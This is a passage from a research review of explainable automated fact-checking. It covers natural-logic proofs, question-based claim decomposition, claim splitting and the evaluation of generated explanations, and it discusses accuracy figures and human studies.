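The language model estimates the second term from the whole claim and its evidence. Suppose one proof has an average of 0.80 for its relations and leads to "supported", to which the model gives a probability of 0.30. Another has an average of 0.70 and leads to "refuted", with a probability of 0.60. The second proof wins by 1.30 to 1.10, even though its relations are less certain. A reader sees the winning proof but not the probability that helped it win. Removing the second term lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%, so the model's probability affects the labels.

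*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) uses no training proofs. Its system, Zero-NatVer, prompts Llama3-8B to split the claim, match the phrases and answer ten versions of the question for each relation. In one example, the claim is that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, and the evidence dates the novels to 1837 and 1836. Comparing "was published before" with the two dates requires knowing which date belongs to which book. The model therefore also writes a comment when it matches the phrases, in this case that the evidence refutes the phrase because *Oliver Twist* came later.

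A keyword search reduces the comment to a signal, "supports" or "refutes", which limits the relations the system can choose. Without these signals, accuracy on PUBHEALTH fell from 70.0% to 55.2%. The comment contains the decisive comparison of dates, but the proof omits it. Much of the reasoning behind the labels therefore takes place outside the proof.

Strong and colleagues also asked Llama3-8B for the label directly, with no proof:

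| Dataset | Accuracy with proof | Accuracy without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| PUBHEALTH | 70.0% | 78.2% |
| SciFact | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| HOVER | 60.3% | 57.0% |

The average score is 59.9% with proofs and 62.7% without. Strong and colleagues caution that Llama3 may have seen some of these datasets during training, which could inflate the scores for direct answers.

### What natural logic cannot express

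One FEVER claim is that the television series *Psych* is "neither a drama nor comedy". ProoFVer assigned one negation to the phrase with "neither" and another to the one with "nor". The two cancelled out, so ProoFVer labelled the claim supported, although *Psych* is a comedy drama according to the evidence. Another claim is that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh. ProoFVer produced the same relations with or without the word "mistakenly".

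Dates cause a different error. A claim gave 1934 to 1940 as the years North Vietnam existed, but the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared the start and end years separately and found two alternations, the first of which takes the automaton to "refuted" and the second to "not enough info". If only one year had been wrong, ProoFVer could have labelled the claim refuted.

Natural logic has no arithmetic either. *TabVer* (2024) adds it for evidence in tables, so that a proof can compare the phrase "larger than 12000" with a calculated total of 12,238. Misleading claims are harder to handle. If a politician quotes an accurate figure but omits the context, every phrase may match the evidence, and the automaton will then return "supported". It has no state for PolitiFact's "half-true" verdict or AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label.

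Proofs are also awkward to read. They identify the wrong phrase in a claim more precisely than most prose does, but the reader has to combine the steps and work out why each relation holds. The human studies of ProoFVer and QA-NatVer compared proofs with evidence sentences or other proofs, not with written explanations, so it is unclear whether readers would find proofs or written explanations more useful.

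### From phrases to formulas

The most recent natural-logic systems for fact-checking that Kekatos and colleagues cite are Zero-NatVer and TabVer, both from 2024. In much of the newer work, a language model translates text into a program or logical formula, which other software then executes. VeriFin, one such system in their review, checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems each accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

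Formulas can express comparisons and quantities that natural logic can't, but the translation from claim to formula can be wrong. The software may then correctly prove something the claim does not mean, and the valid proof makes the error harder to notice. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tests whether a formula is logically equivalent to an acceptable reading of the original sentence. Kekatos and colleagues found no study of how often such mistranslations occur in fact-checking. They also point out that FEVER, AVeriTeC and similar datasets contain no reference proofs, so a system that gives a sound proof scores no higher than one that outputs only the same label.

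## Breaking a claim into questions

Most people can check a question and its answer more easily than a logical formula. Checking the claim that the baseball executive Lee MacPhail died at his home at the age of 92 takes two questions, because the claim has two parts.

| Question | Answer in the claim | Answer in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did MacPhail die? | At his home | At his home in Delray Beach, Florida |
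| How old was he? | 92 | 95 |

The first pair of answers agrees, but the second does not. The claim is true only if both parts are right, so the label is "refuted". The reader sees the questions and answers, perhaps followed by a sentence such as "MacPhail did die at home, but he was 95, not 92."

Like ProoFVer's proofs, the questions and answers explain the decision only if the system computes the label from the answers. A language model that also receives the claim may predict the label without using the wrong age.

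The MacPhail claim comes from a test in *Explainable Fact-checking through Question Answering* (Yang, Vega-Oliveros and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's system, BART generates questions and answers from the claim, and another model answers the same questions from the evidence. A neural network turns each pair of answers into a vector, weights the vectors by the importance of the questions, and predicts the label from the weighted sum. Apart from the claim's effect on the weights, the label depends only on the answers.

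For MacPhail, the system used ten questions. Five ask his age in different words, and together they received 84% of the weight. Two others ask where he died, and for both the answers being compared are "home" and "Delray Beach, Florida". These answers are compatible, but a rule that required matching answers would have counted them as errors. The network gave each of these two questions only about 4% of the weight. It computes the weights from the claim and the questions alone, so the compatibility of the answers can't have been the reason.

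This system labelled 73.4% of test claims correctly, compared with 74.6% for a classifier that read the claim and evidence directly. Tying the label to the answers therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Both systems received the right evidence and did not have to search for it.

### Briefs for people who check claims

*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) introduced QABriefs, which are sets of about three questions and answers per claim. A person reads the brief before checking the claim and deciding the verdict.

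Crowd workers read a claim and the fact-checking article about it, then wrote two to five questions that retraced the journalist's investigation. The instructions discouraged yes-or-no questions. Other workers rejected questions that were redundant or only rephrased the claim, and edited unclear ones. To answer the questions, workers used a search engine that excluded fact-checking sites and mostly copied passages of up to 250 words. If they found no answer, they explained why, and a second group tried again. The dataset has 6,897 claims and 21,168 questions.

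One brief concerns the claim that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, "has an overturned record close to 80%". According to its answers, the median reversal rate for all federal circuits was around 70%, while the Ninth Circuit's rate was 2.50 cases per thousand. These rates must have different denominators, probably the cases the Supreme Court reviewed for the first and all the cases the circuit decided for the second, but the brief does not explain this.

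QABriefer, the system that generates briefs, uses BART to write questions one at a time from the claim, its source and the earlier questions. It takes the top search result for each question, and a second BART model writes an answer from that page.

Fan and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge 500 claims and graduate student volunteers judge 100. Everyone had a search bar, and some also had a brief. Compared with the search bar alone, QABriefs raised the crowd workers' accuracy by 10% and cut their average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 4%, and they were about 20% faster. Briefs written by people helped more than generated ones. Giving crowd workers a relevant Wikipedia passage instead of a brief did not improve their accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from having something to read.

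The briefs also made people overconfident. About 45% of crowd workers given a human-written brief never used the search bar, although accuracy was lower without it.

### Questions that depend on the fact-check

The people who wrote the questions for QABriefs had read the fact-check, which a system checking a new claim would not have. Ousidhoum, Yuan and Vlachos (2022), in *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking*, found that some of the questions mention people or events that appear only in the fact-check, or assume that the claim is true or false. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later went further, writing that many of the questions are impossible to generate from the claim alone.

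Marco Rubio claimed that the elections department in Broward County, Florida, "has a history of violating the law". A human-written question in the dataset asks how Rubio will oversee that the election is done correctly, but the claim doesn't mention him overseeing an election.

Ousidhoum and colleagues' system, Varifocal, picks out phrases from a claim and generates a question about each. One version also uses the claim's source and date. Three raters judged 250 questions about 25 claims, scoring relevance from 0 to 1 and informativeness from 0 to 3.

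| Source of questions | Relevance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Varifocal, claim only | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| Human-written, from QABriefs | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| BART, as in QABriefer | 0.67 | 1.49 |

The comparison favours Varifocal. Under the guidelines, a question was relevant only if it mentioned entities related to the claim, its source or its date. A question about something else in the article could therefore lose marks even if the verdict depended on it. The raters also gave full marks for informativeness to "Did the Broward elections department violate the law?", which nearly repeats the claim. Fan and colleagues told their workers to reject questions like that.

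### Literal and implied questions

When a claim misleads through what it leaves unsaid, the most important question is missing from its wording. A Facebook post claimed that Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million worth of Tesla shares the day before Joe Biden issued an order making all federal vehicles electric. The literal questions, which anyone could derive from the claim, are whether she bought the shares and whether the order covers all federal vehicles. The implied question, which the post only hints at, is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, and PolitiFact concluded that it was not.

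Chen, Sriram and colleagues (*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, 2022) built ClaimDecomp to include both literal and implied questions. They chose 1,200 PolitiFact claims with more than three verbs, since short claims often depend on a single statistic. Two annotators per claim read PolitiFact's justification and wrote yes-or-no questions that it answers. The average claim has about two literal questions and one implied question.

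More than three-quarters of the implied questions require knowledge of the subject or of the claim's background. Others depend on what the speaker meant or on careful use of statistics. For example, a claim that the United States has far more gun deaths than any other country raises the question of whether it also has the highest rate.

Chen and colleagues trained T5, a text-generation model, to write the questions from the claim alone. It recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When the model also received PolitiFact's justification, these figures rose to 95% and 50%. Many of the questions therefore depend on the fact-check and can't be derived from the claim's wording, the same problem Ousidhoum and colleagues had found in QABriefs.

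To turn answers into one of PolitiFact's six labels, Chen and colleagues used the share of questions answered "yes":

score = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

They divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal intervals, from pants-on-fire at the bottom to true at the top. For a claim about how the stock market reacted to the election of three presidents, two of the four answers were "yes". This gives a score of 0.5, or half-true, but PolitiFact had labeled the claim barely-true.

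This rule makes the explanation determine the label, but it is crude. With three questions (annotators wrote 2.7 on average), the possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the label can never be "false" or "half-true". The rule also gives every question the same weight, and it fails if a question is phrased so that "no" supports the claim.

On 50 claims with human-written questions and answers, the rule reached a macro F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for random guessing. Its labels were off by about one step on average. When one of the researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, macro F1 rose to 0.46. The rule was given reliable answers in these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a system that has to find its own answers would perform.

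Chen and colleagues also used the questions to search PolitiFact's articles for relevant paragraphs. The best F1 was 59.6 with human-written questions, 44.7 with generated ones and 40.9 with the claim alone. Most of the possible gain over the claim alone therefore depends on generating better questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that these articles appeared after the claims, so a system checking a new claim could not use them.

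### Running a claim as a program

ProgramFC, introduced in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), computes its label with logical operations instead of a share of answers. Codex, a language model trained on computer code, receives 20 examples of claims with their programs and writes a program for a new claim. The program can call three functions. Question returns an answer, Verify labels a simple statement true or false, and Predict combines earlier results using "and", "or" and "not".

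Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada:

| Step | Function | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | James Cameron was born in Canada | True |
| 2 | Question | Who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify | Christopher Nolan was born in Canada | False |
| 4 | Predict | Step 1 and step 3 | False |

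Codex writes the whole program before anything runs, so step 3 initially contains a placeholder for the director. Once step 2 returns "Christopher Nolan", the software inserts the name and can search for evidence about him. A search based only on the original claim would lack his name. For claims that required four pieces of evidence, the share of correct paragraphs found was 37.1% higher with step-by-step searching.

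Another language model, Flan-T5, carries out the Question and Verify steps. The table compares ProgramFC's macro F1 scores on HOVER with those of Flan-T5 when it labels the whole claim at once. HOVER's claims require two, three or four reasoning steps, or "hops".

| Hops | Flan-T5, correct evidence | ProgramFC, correct evidence | Flan-T5, retrieved evidence | ProgramFC, retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
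| 2 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 55.4 | 57.7 |

The advantage grows from 2 points to nearly 9 with the correct evidence. It is never much more than 3 points with retrieved evidence, presumably because a good program can't make up for missing evidence.

These scores come from running five programs per claim and taking the majority label, so a reader who sees only one of the five may see one that returned a different label. Using a single program gave slightly lower scores in most tests but a higher score, 59.2, on four-hop claims with retrieved evidence.

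Like the relations in ProoFVer, the steps determine the label but don't show what led the model to each result.

The program can also be wrong. Pan and colleagues examined 100 incorrectly labelled claims for each number of hops. For two hops, a faulty program caused 29% of the errors and faulty execution caused the rest. For four hops, a faulty program caused 77%. For the claim that the ghost town of Emery is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike, the program found a city near Emery and then checked whether it was near the city close to the turnpike. If they are the same city, this step checks whether a city is near itself.

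HOVER's claims state what needs checking, but other claims leave it implicit. Checking the claim that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop requires knowing when he lived and when the laptop was invented, and the claim mentions neither date. In preliminary tests, Codex struggled to write correct programs for such claims. ProgramFC also takes four to five times as long as labelling a claim directly.

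### Answers shown beside a label

ProgramFC plans every step in advance, whereas QACheck chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. *QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the claim that sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea, which is broken into the questions of how deep the sea is and how far sunlight penetrates water. After each answer, InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, judges whether the answer is useful and whether the system has enough information to check the claim. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

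Another model, the "reasoner", then receives the claim, questions and answers and produces a label with a written rationale. No rule requires the label to follow from the answers.

By default, QACheck has InstructGPT "recite" a passage relevant to the question from memory, and a reader model takes the answer from it. The interface displays this passage as supporting evidence, although it may not appear in any source. The system can search Wikipedia instead, but the reported scores seem to come from the default method.

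On HOVER, QACheck's macro F1 was 55.7, 54.7 and 52.4 on two-, three- and four-hop claims. Asking InstructGPT for the label directly gave 56.5, 51.8 and 49.7. Pan and colleagues write that QACheck did better than direct prompting, but on two-hop claims it did slightly worse.

*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) describes HiSS, which works on real news claims. One such claim is that Donald Trump said he loves war, "including with nukes". When a language model reasoned through this claim in one pass, it labelled the claim true and invented speeches that Trump supposedly gave as president. It did not examine the part about nuclear weapons.

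HiSS has the model split the claim into smaller ones, then generate and answer questions about each, such as what Trump's exact words were. Before answering, the model indicates whether it is confident. If not, the system adds the top Google result to the prompt, excluding pages whose URLs identify them as fact-checks. Trump had said he loved war "in a certain way", and his remark about nuclear weapons concerned Japan acquiring them. PolitiFact rated the claim half-true.

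On RAWFC and LIAR, HiSS improved macro F1 by an average of 4.95% over classifiers trained for the task. But as in QACheck, a model generates the final label, so the label may not depend on the answers. The model can also skip the search if it wrongly outputs that it is confident.

### When splitting a claim hurts

Many later systems split a claim into smaller statements, or sub-claims, instead of questions. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested when this helps. They retrieved evidence for each sub-claim, had a "verifier" model score how well the evidence supported it, and combined the scores. They split claims in three ways. FActScore splits text into the smallest possible facts, VeriScore keeps only statements it classifies as verifiable, and the third method comes from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing would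 score 50. AlignScore was the weakest verifier overall.

| Claims and verifier | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp, AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp, MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp, GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |

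Splitting claims mostly helped AlignScore but lowered every score for MiniCheck, by almost 9 points in the worst case. Even with splitting, AlignScore did not reach MiniCheck's accuracy on whole claims.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(part) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

A is the verifier's accuracy on a whole claim or a part of one. The error rate from one search is e, the error rate from all the searches for the parts is R, and the error rate from splitting the claim is D. Suppose e is 0.05, D is 0.10 and R is 0.12. If splitting raises a weak verifier's A from 0.60 to 0.80, overall accuracy rises from 0.57 to 0.63. If it raises a strong verifier's A only from 0.85 to 0.90, overall accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.71. Hu and colleagues did not measure D or R, so the formula could explain the pattern but does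 not prove its cause.

Their way of combining scores may add to the problem. They took the harmonic mean of the sub-claim scores and accepted a claim if the result was above 0.5. Three sub-claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25, so one mistaken score can cause the system to reject a true claim. Such a mistake is more likely when a claim is split into more parts.

Splitting can also change what the system is checking. One claim was that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised Emmanuel Macron. The sub-claims kept the cancellations and deportations but dropped the cause, so they could all be true even if the cause was false. In a worse case, the claim was that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The model produced four statements that the men had not founded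 these institutions. Evidence supporting those statements would count as support for the false claim.

Longer texts benefited more from splitting. In tests on combinations of one to nine sentences from a chatbot's answers, results were best with no more sub-claims than sentences. Having a model review and correct its own splits also helped. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this self-correction raised FActScore's balanced accuracy on a set of ChatGPT answers from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 for no splitting.

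*MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it checked the facts in a claim separately instead of checking the whole claim. It advises against splitting claims until doing so brings a clear benefit, because splitting multiplied the cost by two to four.

Later work keeps the splitting but adjusts it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small network to choose how finely to split text for a particular verifier, because verifiers did not always do best on the smallest facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets formal limits on splitting instead of learning them. The splits may now be fairly reliable. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 splits that found problems in 11, most of them minor. None of the splits left out or invented information. However, *VetScore* checks answers to veterinary questions, and political claims may be harder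 to split.

Finding evidence for each part of a claim remains difficult. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for every sub-claim did not help on two of the datasets and could make results worse. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when the system left a compound statement whole, it sometimes accepted the statement on evidence for only one part.

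It is also unclear whether these explanations help professional fact-checkers. Fan and colleagues tested their briefs on crowd workers and students, and did not claim the results would apply to professionals. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* still lists this as a question for future work, since explanations for each sub-claim might help journalists find missing evidence or only give them more to read.

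## Measuring the quality of an explanation

Finding out whether an explanation helps its readers takes time and money, so most papers report a ROUGE score instead.

### What word overlap misses

In the oil-spill example, leaving out "not" reversed the meaning, but ROUGE-2 was still 0.80. Such errors lower the score even less in longer texts. Suppose a generated explanation matches an 89-word justification, the average length in LIAR-PLUS, except that it reports "a link" between a vaccine and heart attacks instead of "no link". Its ROUGE-1 is about 0.99 and its ROUGE-2 about 0.98.

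In PUBHEALTH, the reference explanation for a false claim about Obamacare and hospital admissions is little more than the claim with "does not require" inserted. A generator that copied the false claim would score 0.90 on ROUGE-1 and 0.86 on ROUGE-2.

In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) trained the text-generation model T5 with five ways of supplying search results. The ROUGE-1 scores all fell between 25.0 and 25.7, yet for the same claim one version could answer "True" and another "False". ROUGE can also miss agreement between explanations. In response to a claim that Britain's Test and Trace programme tested 330,000 people a day for COVID-19, the journalist's explanation gives the real number as around 52,000. The explanation from one of the better models gives 366,397 people in a week, which is also about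 52,000 a day, but ROUGE does not count the two figures as a match.

### Three kinds of coherence

Kotonya and Toni proposed three properties that depend on what an explanation's sentences state. In the definitions below, C is the claim, eᵢ and eⱼ are any sentences of the explanation, ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

- Strong global coherence: eᵢ ⊨ C for every i. Every sentence entails the claim.
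- Weak global coherence: eᵢ ⊭ ¬C for every i. No sentence contradicts the claim.
- Local coherence: eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ for every i and j. No two sentences contradict each other.

One true claim in PUBHEALTH is that a list of chemicals, laid out like a food label, accurately gives the composition of a banana. The explanation is a single sentence, which confirms that the list is accurate and adds that a chemistry teacher made the original for a lesson on the fear of chemicals. Kotonya and Toni present it as satisfying strong, weak and local coherence. But if an editor split it in two, the sentence about the teacher would no longer entail the claim, so strong coherence would fail, although weak and local coherence would still hold. Strong coherence therefore penalises useful background, and the result can depend on how the explanation is divided into sentences.

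The definitions of global coherence suit false claims even less. A good explanation of a false claim contradicts the claim, so it fails both the strong and the weak version. Kotonya and Toni made an exception by counting a contradiction as neutral if the claim's label is "false". With this exception the explanation can pass weak coherence, but it still fails strong coherence, which requires entailment. Worse, an explanation that wrongly endorses a false claim can satisfy both. A more natural rule would require the explanation of a false claim to entail the claim's negation, but even that leaves out claims labelled "mixture", such as the one about the expired pancake mix, where Snopes's explanation has to support part of the claim and contradict the rest.

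### What people and NLI models found

Five annotators evaluated the explanations of 25 claims, and three NLI models then evaluated the explanations in the whole test set. The table gives the share of explanations with each property and the range across the three models.

| Explanations | Strong, people | Strong, NLI | Weak, people | Weak, NLI | Local, people | Local, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
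| Journalists' | 76.8% | 1.3–8.7% | 98.4% | 75.9–87.6% | 65.6% | 52.1–55.2% |
| General summariser | 53.6% | 0.5–8.3% | 88.8% | 76.4–89.5% | 58.1% | 48.0–51.3% |
| Health summariser | 60.4% | 0.6–7.6% | 76.8% | 76.2–89.7% | 59.3% | 60.1–64.6% |

The NLI models almost never classified explanations as strongly coherent, and Kotonya and Toni concluded that entailment approximates strong coherence poorly. But it is very unlikely that the annotators were applying the formal definition. Only about half of PUBHEALTH's claims are true, and a correct explanation of a claim that isn't true does not entail the claim, so the annotators' figure of 76.8% is too high for that definition unless the 25 claims were unusual. The published sample questions are about whether any phrases in the explanation disagree with each other and which label the reader would give the claim. The annotators were probably judging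 whether the explanation fitted the claim and its label, which is a more sensible test than the formal definition.

Kotonya and Toni call the NLI models reliable for the other two properties, but say a larger study would have to confirm this. The models' average scores are fairly close to people's, but they differ in how they rank the systems and in the gaps between them. For weak coherence, people scored the journalists' explanations more than 20 points above the health summariser's, while one NLI model gave a gap of 3.5 points and the other two gave none. For local coherence, people rated the journalists highest, while all three NLI models rated the health summariser highest. People also agreed poorly with one another. On the general summariser's explanations, their kappa was between 0.06 and 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

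A better NLI model changes the scores considerably. For *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan and colleagues rebuilt the three coherence measures because the original code was unpublished. With a model trained on several NLI datasets, the journalists' explanations scored 22.0% for strong, 93.0% for weak and 75.2% for local coherence.

High coherence scores did not mean that explanations were good. Llama-70B, given the label and a few examples, scored 30.4%, 94.3% and 81.1% on the three coherence measures, all above the journalists, but only 32.7% of its explanations passed the human test of content. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 1.4% for strong coherence, yet 76.9% of its explanations passed. An explanation can entail a true claim just by restating it, or avoid endorsing a false one just by denying it, as when Llama-70B wrote only that the Amber Alert programme "was not shut down". All the automatic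 measures in that study, including ROUGE, correlated weakly with human judgement.

### Removing citations and putting them back

None of the three properties involves the evidence, so an explanation that contains an invented fact can satisfy all of them. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) tested whether a passage cited in an explanation supports the sentence that cites it, which is one part of groundedness.

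They took 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset with numbered evidence passages for each claim. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 received the claim, its label and a selection of passages, and wrote explanations with the passage numbers in brackets. The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose one passage and delete its number wherever it appears in the explanation.
2. Show an annotator the passage and the explanation, and ask which sentences should cite it. The answer can be none.
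3. Compare the annotator's choice with the sentences that did cite it, using precision, recall and F1.

One false claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar for every share of a photograph of a sick boy. If one sentence of the explanation cites a passage stating that Facebook makes no such donations, and the annotator picks that sentence and another, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Annotators see the whole explanation because a sentence beginning "Such posts" is hard to understand without the previous sentence.

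Five people judged each claim. GPT-4's explanations had an average F1 of 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected its own. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.53, and LLaMA2 scored 0.49 in both cases. LLaMA2 copied some of its citations from the instructions in its prompt.

These F1 scores don't give the share of wrong citations, because F1 also falls when two sentences rest on the same passage and only one cites it, even if that citation is correct. Xing and colleagues come closer by counting the explanations in which every passage reached an F1 of at least 0.6. People had checked only one passage per claim, so GPT-4 checked all the passages for this count. With evidence selected by people, 69% of GPT-4's explanations had at least one doubtful attribution, compared with 77% of GPT-3.5's and 83% of LLaMA2's.

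The pass rate depended heavily on the judge. GPT-3.5 passed 66% of the same GPT-4 explanations, and the language model Mistral passed 19%. GPT-4's judgments were closest to those of the human annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the other language models. Two NLI models scored only 0.34 and 0.29, probably because they were given each sentence out of context.

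Xing and colleagues also conclude that evidence selected by people is essential, since only 9% of GPT-4's explanations passed when the model selected the evidence itself. Part of that drop is due to the number of passages, because every passage has to pass and GPT-4 selected about five per claim, while people selected about three. Even if its passages had been as likely to pass as those selected by people, the rate would have dropped to roughly 15%. The human annotators, who judged one passage per claim, had scored GPT-4 higher when it selected its own evidence.

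### Automatic judges

Researchers can also train a model on people's ratings. Feher and colleagues had 41 crowd workers assess 2,621 generated explanations, with three workers rating each one. All three agreed on only 12% to 24% of explanations, depending on the question, whereas three people answering yes or no at random would all agree 25% of the time. Feher and colleagues therefore kept only the workers who agreed with the others most often, and used ChatGPT to break ties on the more objective questions.

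They then trained DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, to predict the answers, and scored its predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. MCC suits imbalanced data such as these, where only 135 explanations contradicted themselves.

| What the judge predicts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Explanation contradicts the article | MCC 0.72 |
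| Explanation contradicts itself | MCC 0.76 |
| Explanation adds unsupported information | MCC 0.71 |
| Explanation is convincing | MCC 0.03 |
| Overall quality | Rank correlation 0.30 |

The first three scores are encouraging, though the filtering made the task easier and ChatGPT produced some of the answers attributed to humans. Convincingness was unpredictable, perhaps because the workers did not agree on it.

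Prompted language models can judge explanations without training on ratings, but they need detailed instructions. *FinGrAct* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2025) measures "actionability", meaning whether an explanation identifies the errors in a false claim, corrects them and gives sources. GPT-4 first lists the claim's errors, then checks the explanation for each one. Errors, corrections and links earn up to two points each, and the total out of 6 is scaled to a score out of 5. An explanation that identifies both errors in a claim, corrects one and has no links gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, or 2.5 after scaling.

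On 203 claims, FinGrAct's scores correlated at 0.46 with the average of three people's ratings. The correlation was 0.33 for Prometheus, a general-purpose judge that uses a scoring guide, and 0.15 for G-Eval, which received only a definition of the property. In this test, all three judged the links from memory, without opening them.

Even 0.46 is modest. Language models are much better judges when they have a known answer to compare with. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which covers ordinary question answering, 27 of 54 models reached human-level agreement.

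Judges can also favour their own writing. Eldifrawi and colleagues found this bias in every judge they tested, though it was weakest in FinGrAct. It is a concern for G-Defense, the 2026 system, because GPT-3.5 writes its explanations and Wang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to rate them for misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. As a check, they compared the misleadingness ratings with how far the system's labels were from the correct ones, and had five people rate the explanations of 30 claims. The comparison with labels can reveal when a judge approves of wrong verdicts, but not when it overrates the reasoning behind correct ones.

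### What explanations do to readers

Ratings of any kind are a proxy for whether people judge claims better after reading an explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that other crowd workers had written from Wikipedia to fool people. Half the claims were true. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw Wikipedia passages, a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides.

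| Readers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, readers were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, readers did worse than with neither. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so readers with explanations did no better than if they had accepted its verdicts.

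By these figures, explanations help readers more than passages do only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, and this higher accuracy favours explanations on average. But it doesn't protect readers when the model is wrong, and people may check less as errors become rarer.

Showing people explanations both for and against a claim reduced the harm from wrong explanations, but it also reduced the benefit of right ones, because ChatGPT could argue for a falsehood. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but in its explanation supporting the claim, ChatGPT simply stated that he was third.

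Readers who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places for his death and burial. This explanation would rightly score lower on local coherence. But if a developer removes the contradictions without correcting the verdicts, readers lose the clue they rely on most to spot a wrong explanation.

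Persuasiveness is a poor measure of an explanation's quality because misleading explanations can also persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. The conversations could raise belief in the conspiracy as well as lower it, and participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. The study did not test fact-checks, but a survey asking readers how informative an explanation was could also favour misleading ones.

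### What fact-checkers ask for

Crowd workers and professionals may also want different things from an explanation. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents for *Show Me the Work*. The paper cites an earlier study in which written explanations helped lay people spot false information but did not help journalists.

The interviewees wanted above all to be able to repeat the work. A Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to turn to. The interviewees likewise expected software to show what it searched for, which sources it checked and why it chose them. They preferred primary sources, such as court records and official data, to the news articles and Wikipedia pages that most systems use.

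They also wanted to know the reasons for any doubt. Several did not know how to interpret a confidence score, and one asked what separates 65 from 74. The Polish fact-checker said that a bare "70%" would make him more sceptical, but that a warning that a key report came from a scientist with many retracted papers would be "amazing". They also wanted to know what evidence was missing so that they could ask an expert for it.

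Ten interviews, all in English, can't establish what the whole profession needs. But ROUGE and the coherence properties measure none of the needs the interviewees described, and citation recovery and FinGrAct cover only the sources. An explanation could name every source correctly and still leave out the searches that found nothing.

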